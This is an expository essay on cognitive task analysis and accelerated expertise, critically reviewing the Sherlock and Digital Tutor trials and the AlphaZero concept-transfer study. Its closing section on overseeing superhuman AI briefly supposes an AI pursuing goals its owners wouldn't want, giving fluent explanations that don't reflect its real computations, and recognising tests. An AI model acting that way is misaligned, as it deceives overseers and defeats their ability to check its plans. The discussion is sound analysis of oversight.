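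The study is also weak evidence for CTA. A software expert wrote the five tasks and the company's instructional designers finalised them, but Thomson describes no interviews or observations to find out what experts leave unsaid. The trainees who did best had practised on tasks much like the ones in the test. That is a good reason to build courses around whole tasks, as van Merriënboer recommended, wherever the content comes from. Although the company called its report a "job impact" study, it measured performance on set exercises, mostly in computer labs. The results don't include the supervisor ratings that were planned.

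### Twenty-five hours and four years

The best-known claim about saved time is that 20 to 25 hours with Sherlock, the Air Force's tutor for electronic fault-finding, improved technicians about as much as four years on the job. Fletcher and Morrison (2014) repeat this claim in *Accelerating Development of Expertise*. Parker's *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* describes an early field test at two F-15 bases, where airmen spent an average of 20 hours on the tutor.

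In one trial of such a tutor, researchers randomly divided 41 apprentice and journeyman airmen into two groups. One group used the tutor for an hour and a half to two hours a day over about seven days. The other group spent those hours in their usual training, working alongside senior technicians in the shop. Afterwards, the tutored group did better on a written test and when talking through their solutions to faults. This is good evidence that airmen who use the tutor score higher than those who spend the same amount of time in their usual training.

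The four-year figure is a conversion of the kind described above, and it applies to difficult faults that rarely occur. Technicians are slow to learn to find these because they hardly ever see them. If a particular fault occurs twice a year at a base where ten technicians share the work, each of them will see it about once every five years. A tutor can present the fault one day and a variation the next, so most of the time saved is time the technician would have spent waiting for the fault to occur.

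On common faults, which technicians see every week, the same hours of tutoring would probably replace much less experience. So an airman who has finished the tutoring isn't equivalent to a colleague with four more years in the shop. The comparison may also undervalue experience if the best technicians move on to supervisory jobs, because those who remain will seem to have learned little in four years.

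### The Digital Tutor

Sherlock taught one part of a job, whereas the Digital Tutor covered the whole initial training of the Navy's information systems technicians, who keep ships' computers and networks running. The US defence research agency DARPA developed the Digital Tutor with the Navy.

The designers observed and interviewed technicians whose managers, peers and subordinates regarded them as experts, and looked for the experiences, problems and insights that had made them good. They then auditioned civilian specialists in half-hour teaching sessions and chose 24 to tutor sailors, mostly one to one, in a 16-week course. Recruiting the tutors and running this course took about half the funding. The programmers used recordings of the tutoring to build the software. It asked sailors to explain why something had or hadn't worked, and rarely gave a correct answer or a direct hint.

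Fletcher and Morrison, whose institute evaluated the project independently, report a final assessment in 2012 with three groups of 12 people: graduates of the Digital Tutor, graduates of a 35-week classroom course, and technicians with an average of 9.6 years' experience whom commanders had picked as especially capable. For two and a half days, teams of three tried to repair faults taken from reports that ships had sent ashore because their own technicians could not fix the problem. The table gives Hedges's g, with positive values favouring the Digital Tutor.

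| Measure | Compared with classroom graduates | Compared with experienced technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-finding score | 7.98 | 4.19 |
| Avoiding unnecessary steps | 2.10 | 2.26 |
| Avoiding harmful changes | 1.63 | 1.85 |
| Knowledge test | 3.54 | 3.11 |
| Interview by senior technicians | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Security exercise | −0.03 | −0.97 |

An effect of 7.98 is so large that it is little help in predicting the results of another course. Each group had only four teams, and teams usually differ less from each other than individuals do, which increases g. In an earlier assessment that tested people individually, 20 students who had finished seven weeks of the Digital Tutor averaged 26.6 points on 15 faults worth up to five points each, and 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course averaged 5.7, an effect size of 1.86. Neither comparison was a randomised trial, but the classroom graduates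 had slightly higher scores on the military's aptitude test, so the tutor's students don't seem to have started with an advantage in general ability.

These sailors did better after less training, which is more than any of the three claims requires. They also took fewer unnecessary steps than the experienced technicians, so they probably worked more efficiently, although a count of steps doesn't measure time. Comparing 16 weeks with 35 slightly overstates how much training time the tutor saved, because the last 16 weeks of the classroom course prepared students for civilian certificates. It is fairer to compare the tutor's 16 weeks with the first 19 weeks of the course.

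However, the Navy's standard course at the start of the project, a self-paced computer course, was shorter than the Digital Tutor. Sailors had up to 16 weeks to finish it and took about ten. Its graduates scored so badly in the early assessments that the evaluators left them out of the last one. Replacing it with the Digital Tutor would lengthen initial training by about six weeks and, if the results hold up at sea, save years of learning afterwards. The designers chose the longer training deliberately. The software kept everyone on a topic for about a week and gave harder problems to those who finished early, so nobody measured how quickly its students could have matched the classroom graduates.

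It is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the analysis of expertise, because nobody gave the same problems to an ordinary class or had the same tutors teach the ordinary material one to one. The software probably wasn't the main reason. Sailors who had human tutors for all but the first week scored 143.8 on two parts of the knowledge test, and those who later used the finished software scored 157.8, a difference that could be due to chance. The human-tutored group also far outscored technicians with an average of seven years' experience. Both groups of sailors got content from experts, plenty of realistic practice and individual attention, any of which could have produced much of the gain.

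The security exercise can't show whether expert content or individual tutoring mattered more, because the security module lacked both. The main security tutor had to leave soon after the human-tutored course began. His replacements knew less about both security and tutoring, and they taught much of the material in lectures. In both versions of the course, students compared worst with experienced technicians on security. Fletcher and Morrison conclude that designers should model a tutor on people who are expert in both the subject and one-to-one teaching. The interviews with expert technicians probably helped the designers choose good problems, but the results don't measure how much they helped.

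### What can be compressed, and how long it lasts

Robert Hoffman and colleagues discuss this kind of compression in their book *Accelerated Expertise* (2014). They separate three problems: bringing beginners to a basic standard sooner, bringing competent people to a high standard sooner, and making skills last. Their central proposal is to collect difficult cases from experts and give them to trainees in quick succession, with feedback, rather than wait for such cases to come up on the job. They think this can help people become experts sooner, but still expect high proficiency to take long practice on varied cases.

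Sherlock and the Digital Tutor fit that proposal well, since both gave trainees many hard faults in a short time. Equipment faults suit it unusually well because an instructor can insert one, the trainee learns within the hour whether the repair worked, and one fault can have dozens of variations. A case library is harder to build for child protection, where the outcome of a decision may take years to appear and nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Any case library also contains only the difficulties that experts remember or designers think of, and trainees will eventually meet others at work.

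Some learning may also need the real setting. The Digital Tutor's students used the same software as the fleet, but in a classroom on land, without the other duties a technician has on a ship. The Navy kept its own instructors in the room to teach hardware handling and introduce the sailors to naval life, although after four weeks the students outscored a group of Navy instructors on a knowledge test.

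The evidence on retention is thin. The Digital Tutor's final assessment did not track its graduates once they went to sea. In the evaluation of the Sherlock prototype, the tutored airmen still had their advantage six months after the researchers removed the tutor. The mine-detector operators in Afghanistan needed refresher training after a month or more without practice. Practice may explain the difference, since the airmen went back to repairing equipment every day in their shop. If so, a shorter course is safest when trainees start using the skill straight away.

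The developers adapted the Digital Tutor into an 18-week course for unemployed veterans. Institute for Defense Analyses (2017) reports that 97 of 100 veterans finished it, and that the 86 who looked for jobs started on an average of $73,000 a year, typical pay for technicians with three to five years' experience. Most of them had little or no previous experience in the field. This is encouraging evidence of transfer to other work, because the employers had no stake in the project. But there was no comparison group, and starting salaries reflect employers' expectations, which may be wrong.

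### When the analysis pays for itself

A CTA costs money before training begins. *Learning and Training*, a web page of training statistics, lists 79 hours of development for each hour of standard online instruction, 184 for an interactive course and 490 for simulations and games. Analysis is only part of these totals. An invented budget for a small project gives an idea of how large a part.

| Work | Hours | Cost |
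|---|---|---|
| Analyst learns the job and chooses the tasks | 100 | $8,000 |
| Analyst interviews five experts and writes up their accounts | 60 | $4,800 |
| Analyst merges the accounts, checks them and tries them on a novice | 40 | $3,200 |
| Five experts give a day each | 40 | $4,000 |
| Total | 240 | $20,000 |

For a 20-hour course, this comes to 12 hours of analysis per hour of instruction. If the course is interactive and each hour of instruction takes 184 hours to develop, the analysis adds about 6.5% to the work. A PARI project would take far more work because it involves more people and more travel.

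If the only benefit is a shorter course, the number of trainees needed to recover the cost is

N = C / (h × w)

where C is the cost of the analysis, h the hours saved per trainee and w the cost of an hour of a trainee's time. With $20,000 of analysis, five hours saved and $40 an hour, N is 100. If the shorter course means that each trainee needs an extra two-hour refresher later, the net saving is three hours and N rises to 167. An organisation that trains 20 people a year would then need more than eight years, by which time the equipment may have changed and the analysis may need repeating.

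When the new course raises scores but takes just as long, h is zero and saved training time can't cover the cost of the analysis. Any benefit has to come from better or faster work, which can be worth more. The trainees who practised realistic spreadsheet tasks finished the three test tasks 20 minutes sooner than the other trained group. If they did a similar set of tasks every week for 48 weeks a year, each would save 16 hours, worth $640 at the same rate, and 32 trainees would cover a $20,000 analysis within a year. This assumes that the other group doesn't catch up with practice, though it probably would to some extent.

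Larger estimates depend even more on such assumptions. Fletcher and Morrison cite a calculation that bringing a classroom-trained technician up to the Digital Tutor's standard would cost about $180,000 (62%) more than using the tutor. The calculation adds the cost of seven years of on-the-job learning to that of the classroom course. But technicians also do useful work in those years, and the estimate depends on the claim that the tutor replaces all seven.

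The Navy may not need such a large saving. About 2,000 sailors a year enter this training, so saving each of them one 40-hour week, at $40 an hour, would be worth $3.2 million a year. But Fletcher and Morrison point out that the organisation that pays for the analysis may not be the one that benefits. DARPA paid for the Digital Tutor out of a research budget, while any savings would go to the fleet, gradually and years later.

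Small employers have the opposite problem, because they have too few trainees to spread the cost over. A neonatal unit that hires ten nurses a year would take ten years to recover the $20,000 cost of an analysis if it saved five hours per nurse. Ten such units that shared one analysis would recover the cost in a year, if their nurses need to recognise the same signs.

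## Extracting concepts from a superhuman chess system

An interviewer can ask a nurse why an infant worries her, even if she struggles to explain. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, can't answer questions about its moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead examined the numbers inside the program. They looked for ideas that were missing from human games, then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. This is the fullest attempt so far to extract a machine's expert knowledge and teach it to people, as CTA does with the knowledge of human experts.

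### How AlphaZero chooses a move

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. Given a position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. A search then tries continuations, mostly following moves to which the network gives high probabilities. Each time the search reaches a new position, the network estimates the result, and this estimate raises or lowers the rating of the moves that led there. The search visits promising moves more often, and after many rounds AlphaZero plays the move with the best results.

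AlphaZero's search produces a tree of continuations, including those it explored and rejected. An analyst studying fire commanders has no such record and must rely on what the commanders remember.

Each layer of the network turns the position into a new list of numbers. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) had already found many human chess concepts in these lists. They took concepts that ordinary chess programs calculate, such as material (the total value of each side's pieces) and king safety, and tried to predict each one from a weighted sum of the network's numbers. For many concepts this worked better than predicting from the raw board, so the network had evidently computed something relevant. Early in training, AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on material. King safety and mobility (the pieces' freedom to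 move) became important only much later.

These results gave some hope of learning from the program, because its internal numbers were related to ideas that people already use. But McGrath and colleagues point out that they measured only a correlation. Some of the numbers may rise and fall with king safety without AlphaZero using them to protect its king. This kind of search also requires defining the concept beforehand, so it can't find an idea that nobody has had.

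### From a rejected line to a concept vector

To find new ideas, Schut and colleagues started with positions in which skill made a difference, much as Klein and MacGregor looked for fires that a less experienced officer might have handled badly. They took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 points apart on chess's Elo rating scale, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 61% against the weaker. They then searched AlphaZero's games for positions in which the two versions preferred different moves.

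In each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with one that it had explored and rated worse. They ignored pairs that were about equally good, since the choice might have been arbitrary. In the remaining pairs, they assumed that the chosen line had more of some useful quality, or less of a harmful one, than the rejected line. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal activity, called a concept vector, that represented that quality.

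Let z⁺ₜ be the list of numbers at one layer after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the list after t moves of the rejected line. The concept vector v is a list of weights of the same length, and it has to satisfy

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

The dot means that each number is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. For a quality that the plan avoids, the inequality is reversed. Many lists of weights can satisfy these conditions. To keep anything irrelevant out of the concept, Schut and colleagues choose the list with the smallest total size, |v₁| + |v₂| + …, which tends to make most of the weights zero.

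A list of zeros would satisfy every inequality as written and have the smallest possible size. A working version must therefore exclude it, for example by requiring a minimum gap between the two sides of each inequality. The invented example below uses only two numbers for each position and requires a gap of at least 2.

| Move | Chosen line | Rejected line | Gap with v = (1, 0) | Gap with v = (0, 1) |
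|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | (5, 1) | (3, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | (6, 3) | (4, 3) | 2 | 0 |

The vector (1, 0) uses only the first number, which is higher in the chosen line by at least 2 after every move. The vector (0, 1) fails because the second number is sometimes the same in both lines or higher in the rejected one. The vector (2, 1) would also work, with gaps of 7, 3 and 4, but the method picks (1, 0) because its total size is 1 rather than 3. This result doesn't show what the first number means in chess terms. It could be space, pressure on the enemy king, or something with no name.

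In a layer with only two numbers, it takes some luck for any vector to fit. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384, so it is easy to find a vector that fits one position by coincidence. To make this less likely, they added inequalities from rejected lines that follow the chosen line for at least one move before departing from it, but most of the vectors still turned out to be of no use.

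### Which concepts survived

Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that could be taught, so they first tested whether a machine could learn them. For each vector they collected prototypes, which are positions that show the concept strongly, by selecting positions in which AlphaZero's chosen line satisfied the inequalities for that vector. The student was a copy of AlphaZero saved partway through training. They used the latest copy that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes, so that it understood chess but apparently not the concept. They then trained the student to imitate AlphaZero on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others.

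Students learned faster from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of AlphaZero's normal training. As with the four years attributed to Sherlock, the size of this difference partly reflects how slowly normal training teaches these particular positions.

Students who had studied the prototypes of one concept also improved more on random positions than students who had studied random positions. This makes the lessons look less specific to the concept. The prototypes may be better teaching material in general, perhaps because their moves are harder to find.

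This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The article attributes the loss to the rule for choosing the student, not to failed lessons, so the figure doesn't show that 97.6% of AlphaZero's ideas are unteachable. Some rejected concepts may have been so easy that weaker copies already played those positions well. The article doesn't separate these from the ones that a student tried and failed to learn.

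The last filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted how many independent directions each set covered. In the layer with 16,384 numbers, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857. The raw boards showed no such difference (728 and 730), which counts against the possibility that AlphaZero's positions were merely strange and contained no good ideas.

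They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of the directions in AlphaZero's games, and again from the same number of directions in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

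A concept that passes is rare in grandmasters' games, but grandmasters may still know it. A grandmaster may understand a risky plan well and avoid it because a tired human is likely to get it wrong. Schut and colleagues note that people play to beat an opponent with limited time and energy, while AlphaZero's training rewards the best move.

### The test with grandmasters

Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each in the first test and a different four in the second. No two grandmasters had the same concepts. The study had three phases:

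1. The grandmaster chose a move in each puzzle and wrote down the reasoning.
2. The grandmaster studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. The grandmaster solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The players had a fixed amount of time to study the concepts, and Schut and colleagues think unlimited time might have given the players deeper insights.

Nobody described the concepts to the players or told them which puzzles belonged together. The study of owls and wading birds suggests that the players might have learned more from labelled puzzles.

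| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The published table is inconsistent about the fourth grandmaster. It lists the second score as 7 of 15, but the listed improvement of 6 percentage points matches 7 of 16 (44%). The total after teaching is therefore 24 of either 51 or 52, which makes little difference.

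A larger problem is that the standard error is too small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. The average is correct, since the players solved 11 more puzzles across 13 concepts. But they improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, and a score can change only by whole puzzles. The smallest standard error these results allow is 0.32, which comes from five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three unchanged scores and two losses of one.

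With a standard error of 0.32, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles per concept. The improvement would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be very small. The interval also treats the results for the 13 concepts as independent, although they came from only four grandmasters. If each grandmaster had been equally likely to improve or get worse, the chance of all four improving would have been 1 in 16.

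### A concept that one grandmaster began to learn

One grandmaster solved none of four puzzles for a concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. In the first of the two published examples, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster moved it to a sensible central square. AlphaZero moved it further forward, to where a black pawn could force it to move, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen.

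This leaves the black king less well protected, though it looks like a wasted move, because the black pawn has moved forward and can't go back. A few moves later AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. This is normally a bad trade, since players are taught to count a queen as nine points and a knight and bishop together as six. AlphaZero doesn't win anything back at once, but it keeps improving its position while Black's king remains permanently a little exposed. Schut and colleagues say that White is better if the pawn has moved and losing if it hasn't.

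In the other example, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that later lets it sacrifice a pawn on the side of the board where its own king is sheltering. Most players would be reluctant to open up that side. The two puzzles seem alike in that a modest preparatory move is followed, much later, by a sacrifice that breaks a common rule.

That description is a reader's guess, and the researchers' own description is partly a guess too. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the examples have in common. They also compared the concept vector with vectors for known ideas and found a link with space, the area of the board that a side controls. This helps a little, but any competent player already tries to gain space. With a cue in the CTA sense, a player could recognize *when* a sacrifice like this works, but neither the vector nor the description provides one. The grandmaster may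 still have learned the cue from the examples, as a trainee learns what too much resistance feels like.

### Concepts that the players did not learn

The grandmasters made no progress on five of the 13 concepts. Schut and colleagues suggest that some puzzles were harder than others, that some concepts are harder to teach, and that players sometimes overthought a position.

Another of AlphaZero's concepts, which may or may not be among those five, shows why a few examples might not be enough. In one position, White's queen and rooks are gathered near a weakened black king, and most players would capture a pawn there and attack. AlphaZero pulls its queen back and slowly moves its pieces to the opposite side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to organise a defence, but the researchers say it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept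 roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

A player could understand every move of this plan and still not know when to use it. In most positions with so many pieces around the enemy king, attacking is right. To learn the exceptions, a player would need similar-looking positions where attacking is correct, just as the trainee technician needed a case where only one resistance test failed. The grandmasters studied positions where AlphaZero's idea was right and had to work out its limits for themselves.

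### How far to trust the improvement

The study has no comparison group, so nobody knows how much the grandmasters would have improved without learning the concepts. Studying AlphaZero's solutions teaches a player that the answer is often a quiet or ugly move that humans would dismiss, and knowing that could be enough to solve several more puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that top players look for unusual moves anyway, so they are harder to influence in this way. But the first grandmaster went from none to five out of 12, a surprisingly large gain for someone who already looked for such moves. The student networks had also improved on random positions.

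The puzzles before and after also had to be different, because the players had seen the answers to the first set. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, so neither set was harder by design. But each set had four puzzles per concept, so one unusually difficult position can change a score by 25 percentage points.

Researchers could use the same four grandmasters to distinguish learning a concept from learning to expect odd moves. Each player would study half of their concepts and then be tested on all of them. If studying one concept doesn't help with others, and the scores are again 47% and 25%, the test would need about 70 puzzles on the studied concepts and 70 on the unstudied ones for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would be manageable, at about 35 puzzles per player. But if half of the improvement is general, the scores would be 47% and 36%, and the test would need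 about 300 puzzles of each kind, or 150 per player.

Another difficulty is that an answer counts as correct only if it matches AlphaZero's move, just as a Marine's answer in ShadowBox had to match the panel's. AlphaZero is much stronger than its students, so its choice deserves more confidence than a three-member panel's, but another move may be nearly as good and would score nothing. It would be fairer to have a strong program measure how much worse each player's moves were than the best ones, before and after the lesson. Agreement with AlphaZero also can't show whether a player who has learned the concept would notice if AlphaZero were wrong.

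The best move for AlphaZero may not be the best one for a person. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that chess programs' recommendations often depend on precise follow-up moves that are beyond most players. Grandmasters can manage much more than most, but the queen sacrifice loses if White has misjudged the position. A player who learned to recognise the idea but got the details wrong would have done better with the ordinary bishop move.

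Finally, the researchers chose the concepts partly for being teachable. Any idea that the student network failed to learn from examples would not have reached the grandmasters. These could include the ideas furthest from human chess, and the article doesn't report how many there were. The results therefore support the claim that people can learn *some* of what AlphaZero has discovered, but give little indication of how much. The filter may also have excluded ideas that suit humans, since a half-trained copy of AlphaZero is an odd stand-in for a grandmaster. A grandmaster, with decades of experience and the ability to reason about a position, might learn from four examples what the copy could not.

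### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Schut and colleagues call their work a preliminary study and a proof of concept. Other researchers sometimes describe it more confidently. For example, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) lists it among studies that have identified machine-specific concepts transferable to humans, without mentioning that it had four participants.

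Nobody seems to have repeated the test with other players. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that few researchers have tried to use the knowledge in superhuman chess programs to teach people. It uses records from the website Chess.com to choose puzzles that help players improve. A site like that could supply the missing comparison group by giving thousands of strong amateurs either prototypes of one concept or equally difficult puzzles on assorted themes. However, amateurs might not understand ideas that are at the limit of a world champion's understanding.

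*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) shows what a controlled lesson might look like. Learners practised two basic tactics: the fork, in which one piece attacks two others, and the pin, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. All the learners saw the recommended moves. Some got no explanation, some got a placebo that sounded like an explanation but contained nothing useful, and some got a real one. The experiment doesn't test machine knowledge, because the researchers wrote the explanations and the tactics are standard beginner material. A placebo group would be just as useful in a study with grandmasters, where that group could study AlphaZero's moves from positions unrelated to the concept being taught.

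In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching. They used sparse concept vectors to look for six familiar ideas in it, such as control of the centre. In the early layers, the vectors were up to 85% accurate at detecting whether an idea was present in a position. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was typically between 50 and 65%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's deeper layers become increasingly alien.

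That may be so, but a more mundane explanation is that the last layers have to turn a representation of the position into a move, and may no longer need to keep "control of the centre" in a form that a simple weighted sum can recover. Either way, the result is a reason to look for unfamiliar ideas in the late layers, as Schut and colleagues did. It also suggests that such ideas will be hard to describe in terms of known ones.

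Lomasov and colleagues then applied vectors from ordinary chess to Chess960, a variant in which the pieces on the back row start in random order. Accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. They take this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. The drop matters for teaching because a concept vector may be less reliable in positions unlike those it came from.

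The newest extension, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026), describes concepts in words instead of vectors. It also compares the continuations of a good move with those of a worse one, but without looking inside the chess program. A language model proposes differences, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any position. The system tests these on a set of 200,000 positions and keeps the ones that are true more often of winning positions than of losing ones. To explain a particular move, it picks those that best separate the good continuations from the bad, and a language model puts them into ordinary English.

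Press and Golubev include a check that would have been useful in the AlphaZero study. An explanation such as "Black has a pawn on d6" may be true of every good continuation and false of every bad one, yet have nothing to do with who is winning. So they also test each explanation on near misses, in which play follows the good line for a while and then goes wrong. If Black still has a pawn on d6, the explanation fails. Schut and colleagues used similar near misses to find their vectors, but Press and Golubev don't show them to the language model before the test.

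An explanation's score is the lowest of its accuracies on the good positions, the bad positions and the near misses. When the researchers asked the language model Claude Fable 5 to explain moves without their method, its average score was 3.1%. With their method, its average was 29.6%, the highest of the eight models they tried, but most explanations still failed on at least one kind of position. Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred the new kind in 60% of 232 choices (95% confidence interval 48.5 to 70.9%). They judged how well an explanation accounted for a position, and nobody tested whether it improved their own play.

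These explanations are much easier to teach from than a list of 16,384 weights, or even a set of unlabelled puzzles. A coach could put "the opponent's pieces are tied to passive defence" straight into a lesson. But chess lessons already cover many of the ideas the system found, such as being ahead in material or having two bishops against one. The language models that proposed these ideas learned about chess largely from what people have written, so they are likely to describe a strange move in familiar terms. They could easily miss an idea that has no name yet, which is the kind Schut and colleagues were looking for. Researchers could combine the approaches by taking the prototypes of an AlphaZero concept, having a language model propose what they share, and testing the proposals on near misses before showing them to a grandmaster.

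## Could overseers learn what a superhuman AI knows?

A grandmaster who doubts one of AlphaZero's moves can play on and see who wins, but an overseer, the person who decides whether to accept an AI system's plan, often has to decide before anyone knows the result. Suppose an AI that runs power grids better than any engineer recommends switching off a healthy transmission line, and the engineer on duty can't see why. The AI may have detected a pattern in how faults spread that no engineer knows about, made a mistake, or be pursuing a goal its owners wouldn't want. To tell which, the engineer may need a concept that no human has yet.

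### Eliciting knowledge from a person and from an AI

Analysts would face some of the same difficulties with this AI as with a surgeon, but would also have new advantages and problems.

| Part of CTA | Human expert | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the expert | By results, or failing that by reputation | By results, where people can check them |
| Asking about a case | The expert forgets, tires and remembers earlier answers | The analyst can restore the same case and ask again without limit |
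| Looking for unspoken cues | The analyst infers them from behaviour | The analyst can also read the network's internal numbers, which have no labels |
| Comparing accounts | Other experts correct the first one | No human is good enough, and other AI systems may share the same errors |
| Putting the result into words | Experts and analysts share most of a language | There may be no word for the concept |
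| Checking the explanation | By tests on new cases | By tests on new cases, with as many variations as the analyst likes |

Being able to repeat questions is useful because the analyst can change one detail at a time. In Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, shoppers denied that the position of the stockings had influenced them, and changing the order would have shown that they were wrong. The engineer could tell the AI that the afternoon will be freezing instead of mild, then see whether it would still switch off the line. A person asked fifty versions of the question would soon work out what the interviewer was looking for. An AI might also recognise a test, but the analyst can at least start a new conversation for each version.

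The lack of a second expert is harder to make up for. Nurses could approve the signs of infection that their colleagues had described, but nobody can do this for an AI that is better than everyone. Asking another copy of the same AI is like interviewing the same surgeon twice. A different AI is better, but it may have similar blind spots if it learned from similar data.

An AI's explanation may also be fluent and wrong. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a language model's stated reasons may not reflect the computations behind its answer. People also misreport their reasons, but an analyst who knows some surgery can often spot a surgeon's implausible one. This check may fail with a superhuman AI, because the true reason may sound less plausible than a false one.

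*AI Finds A Way* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that AI systems are easier to learn from now that they can justify their actions in English. They are certainly easier to question than AlphaZero, but people don't necessarily learn more from their answers.

### Ultra-strong machine learning

In 1988 the British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a standard for machines that teach. In his terms, a weak learning system improves as it gets more data, and a strong one also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An *ultra-strong* one teaches people well enough that they perform better than people who studied the data alone. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, express the test as a subtraction:

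E = T − A

T is the average score of people who learned from the machine's explanation, and A is the average score of people who studied examples by themselves. Both groups are tested on new cases. Dividing E by the spread of scores within the groups would give an ordinary effect size. E can be negative, since earlier studies found that explanations do harm when they are harder to follow than the problem is to solve.

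The AlphaZero study can't supply this figure because it had no A.

Ai and colleagues tried to teach people how to choose the first test when looking for a single fault in an electrical circuit. The best test divides the possible faults in half. With eight equally likely faults, a test that splits them into four and four provides one bit of information, two and six provides 0.81 bits, and one and seven provides 0.54. Participants' scores depended on how much information their chosen test would provide.

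A program learned this strategy from a handful of circuits and wrote it as code, which language models then turned into plain English. Three language models rated these explanations higher than ones a single language model had written directly, and higher than the hand-made explanations from two earlier studies, even though those had successfully taught people. The researchers still had to check the explanations themselves, and for one of the three lessons they found that some of the highly rated ones made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure.

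In the trial, 40 people studied alone, 62 also read the explanations written by language models, and 42 read short ones written by an expert. They then solved 15 new problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three types of problem.

With groups this size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of about 0.57 standard deviations for the language models' explanations, so it could have missed a smaller one. Among the 56 people who did well at first, those who read the expert's explanation scored 1.08 standard deviations higher on circuits than those who studied alone, and 0.97 higher than those who read the language models' version. This was one of several subgroups that the researchers examined afterwards, so the result needs to be replicated.

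Ai and colleagues think length explains the difference. The expert stated the core rule briefly, whereas the language models wrote longer, well-organised explanations, which the AI judges favoured. If this is right, developers who use AI ratings to improve an AI's explanations could make them worse for learners. The same doubt applies to the tutoring steps that GPT-4o inferred from experts' replies.

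The language models in this trial date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones can surely explain a circuit better. But a model that is good at a task may not be good at teaching it. *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 118 people discussed with a language model how to solve problems, then had to carry out the solutions without it. People generally did better after working with models that scored higher on standard tests, but there were significant exceptions. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers need to work on knowledge transfer as a separate ability.

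People who can carry out a strategy on their own have understood something about it, but they may still be unable to tell when the model has suggested a bad one. Neither trial tested superhuman knowledge, because Ai and colleagues knew the best answer beforehand, and the 118 people in the other trial could carry out the solutions themselves.

### What Go professionals learned

Professional players of the board game Go have been learning from superhuman programs for about a decade. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and the public soon had strong programs too. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used one of these, KataGo, to evaluate 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. A move's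 score is

100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

with both chances in percent. If KataGo's move gives a 50% chance of winning and the player's gives 47%, the player scores 97.

Professionals' scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply. There was no comparison group of players without AI, but such a long flat period makes a coincidence unlikely. Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AI, the first move to depart from a known sequence scored 0.61 points less than other moves. Afterwards, these moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which reduced the gap to 0.09.

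The players could simply have memorised what the programs do. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 had improved too.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred move. These had also improved.

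These tests make it very unlikely that players were only reciting whole games, but they don't rule out memory of smaller pieces. Go players learn standard sequences for the corners of the board. Four familiar corners can combine into a position that nobody has seen before, and a player can still handle each corner from memory.

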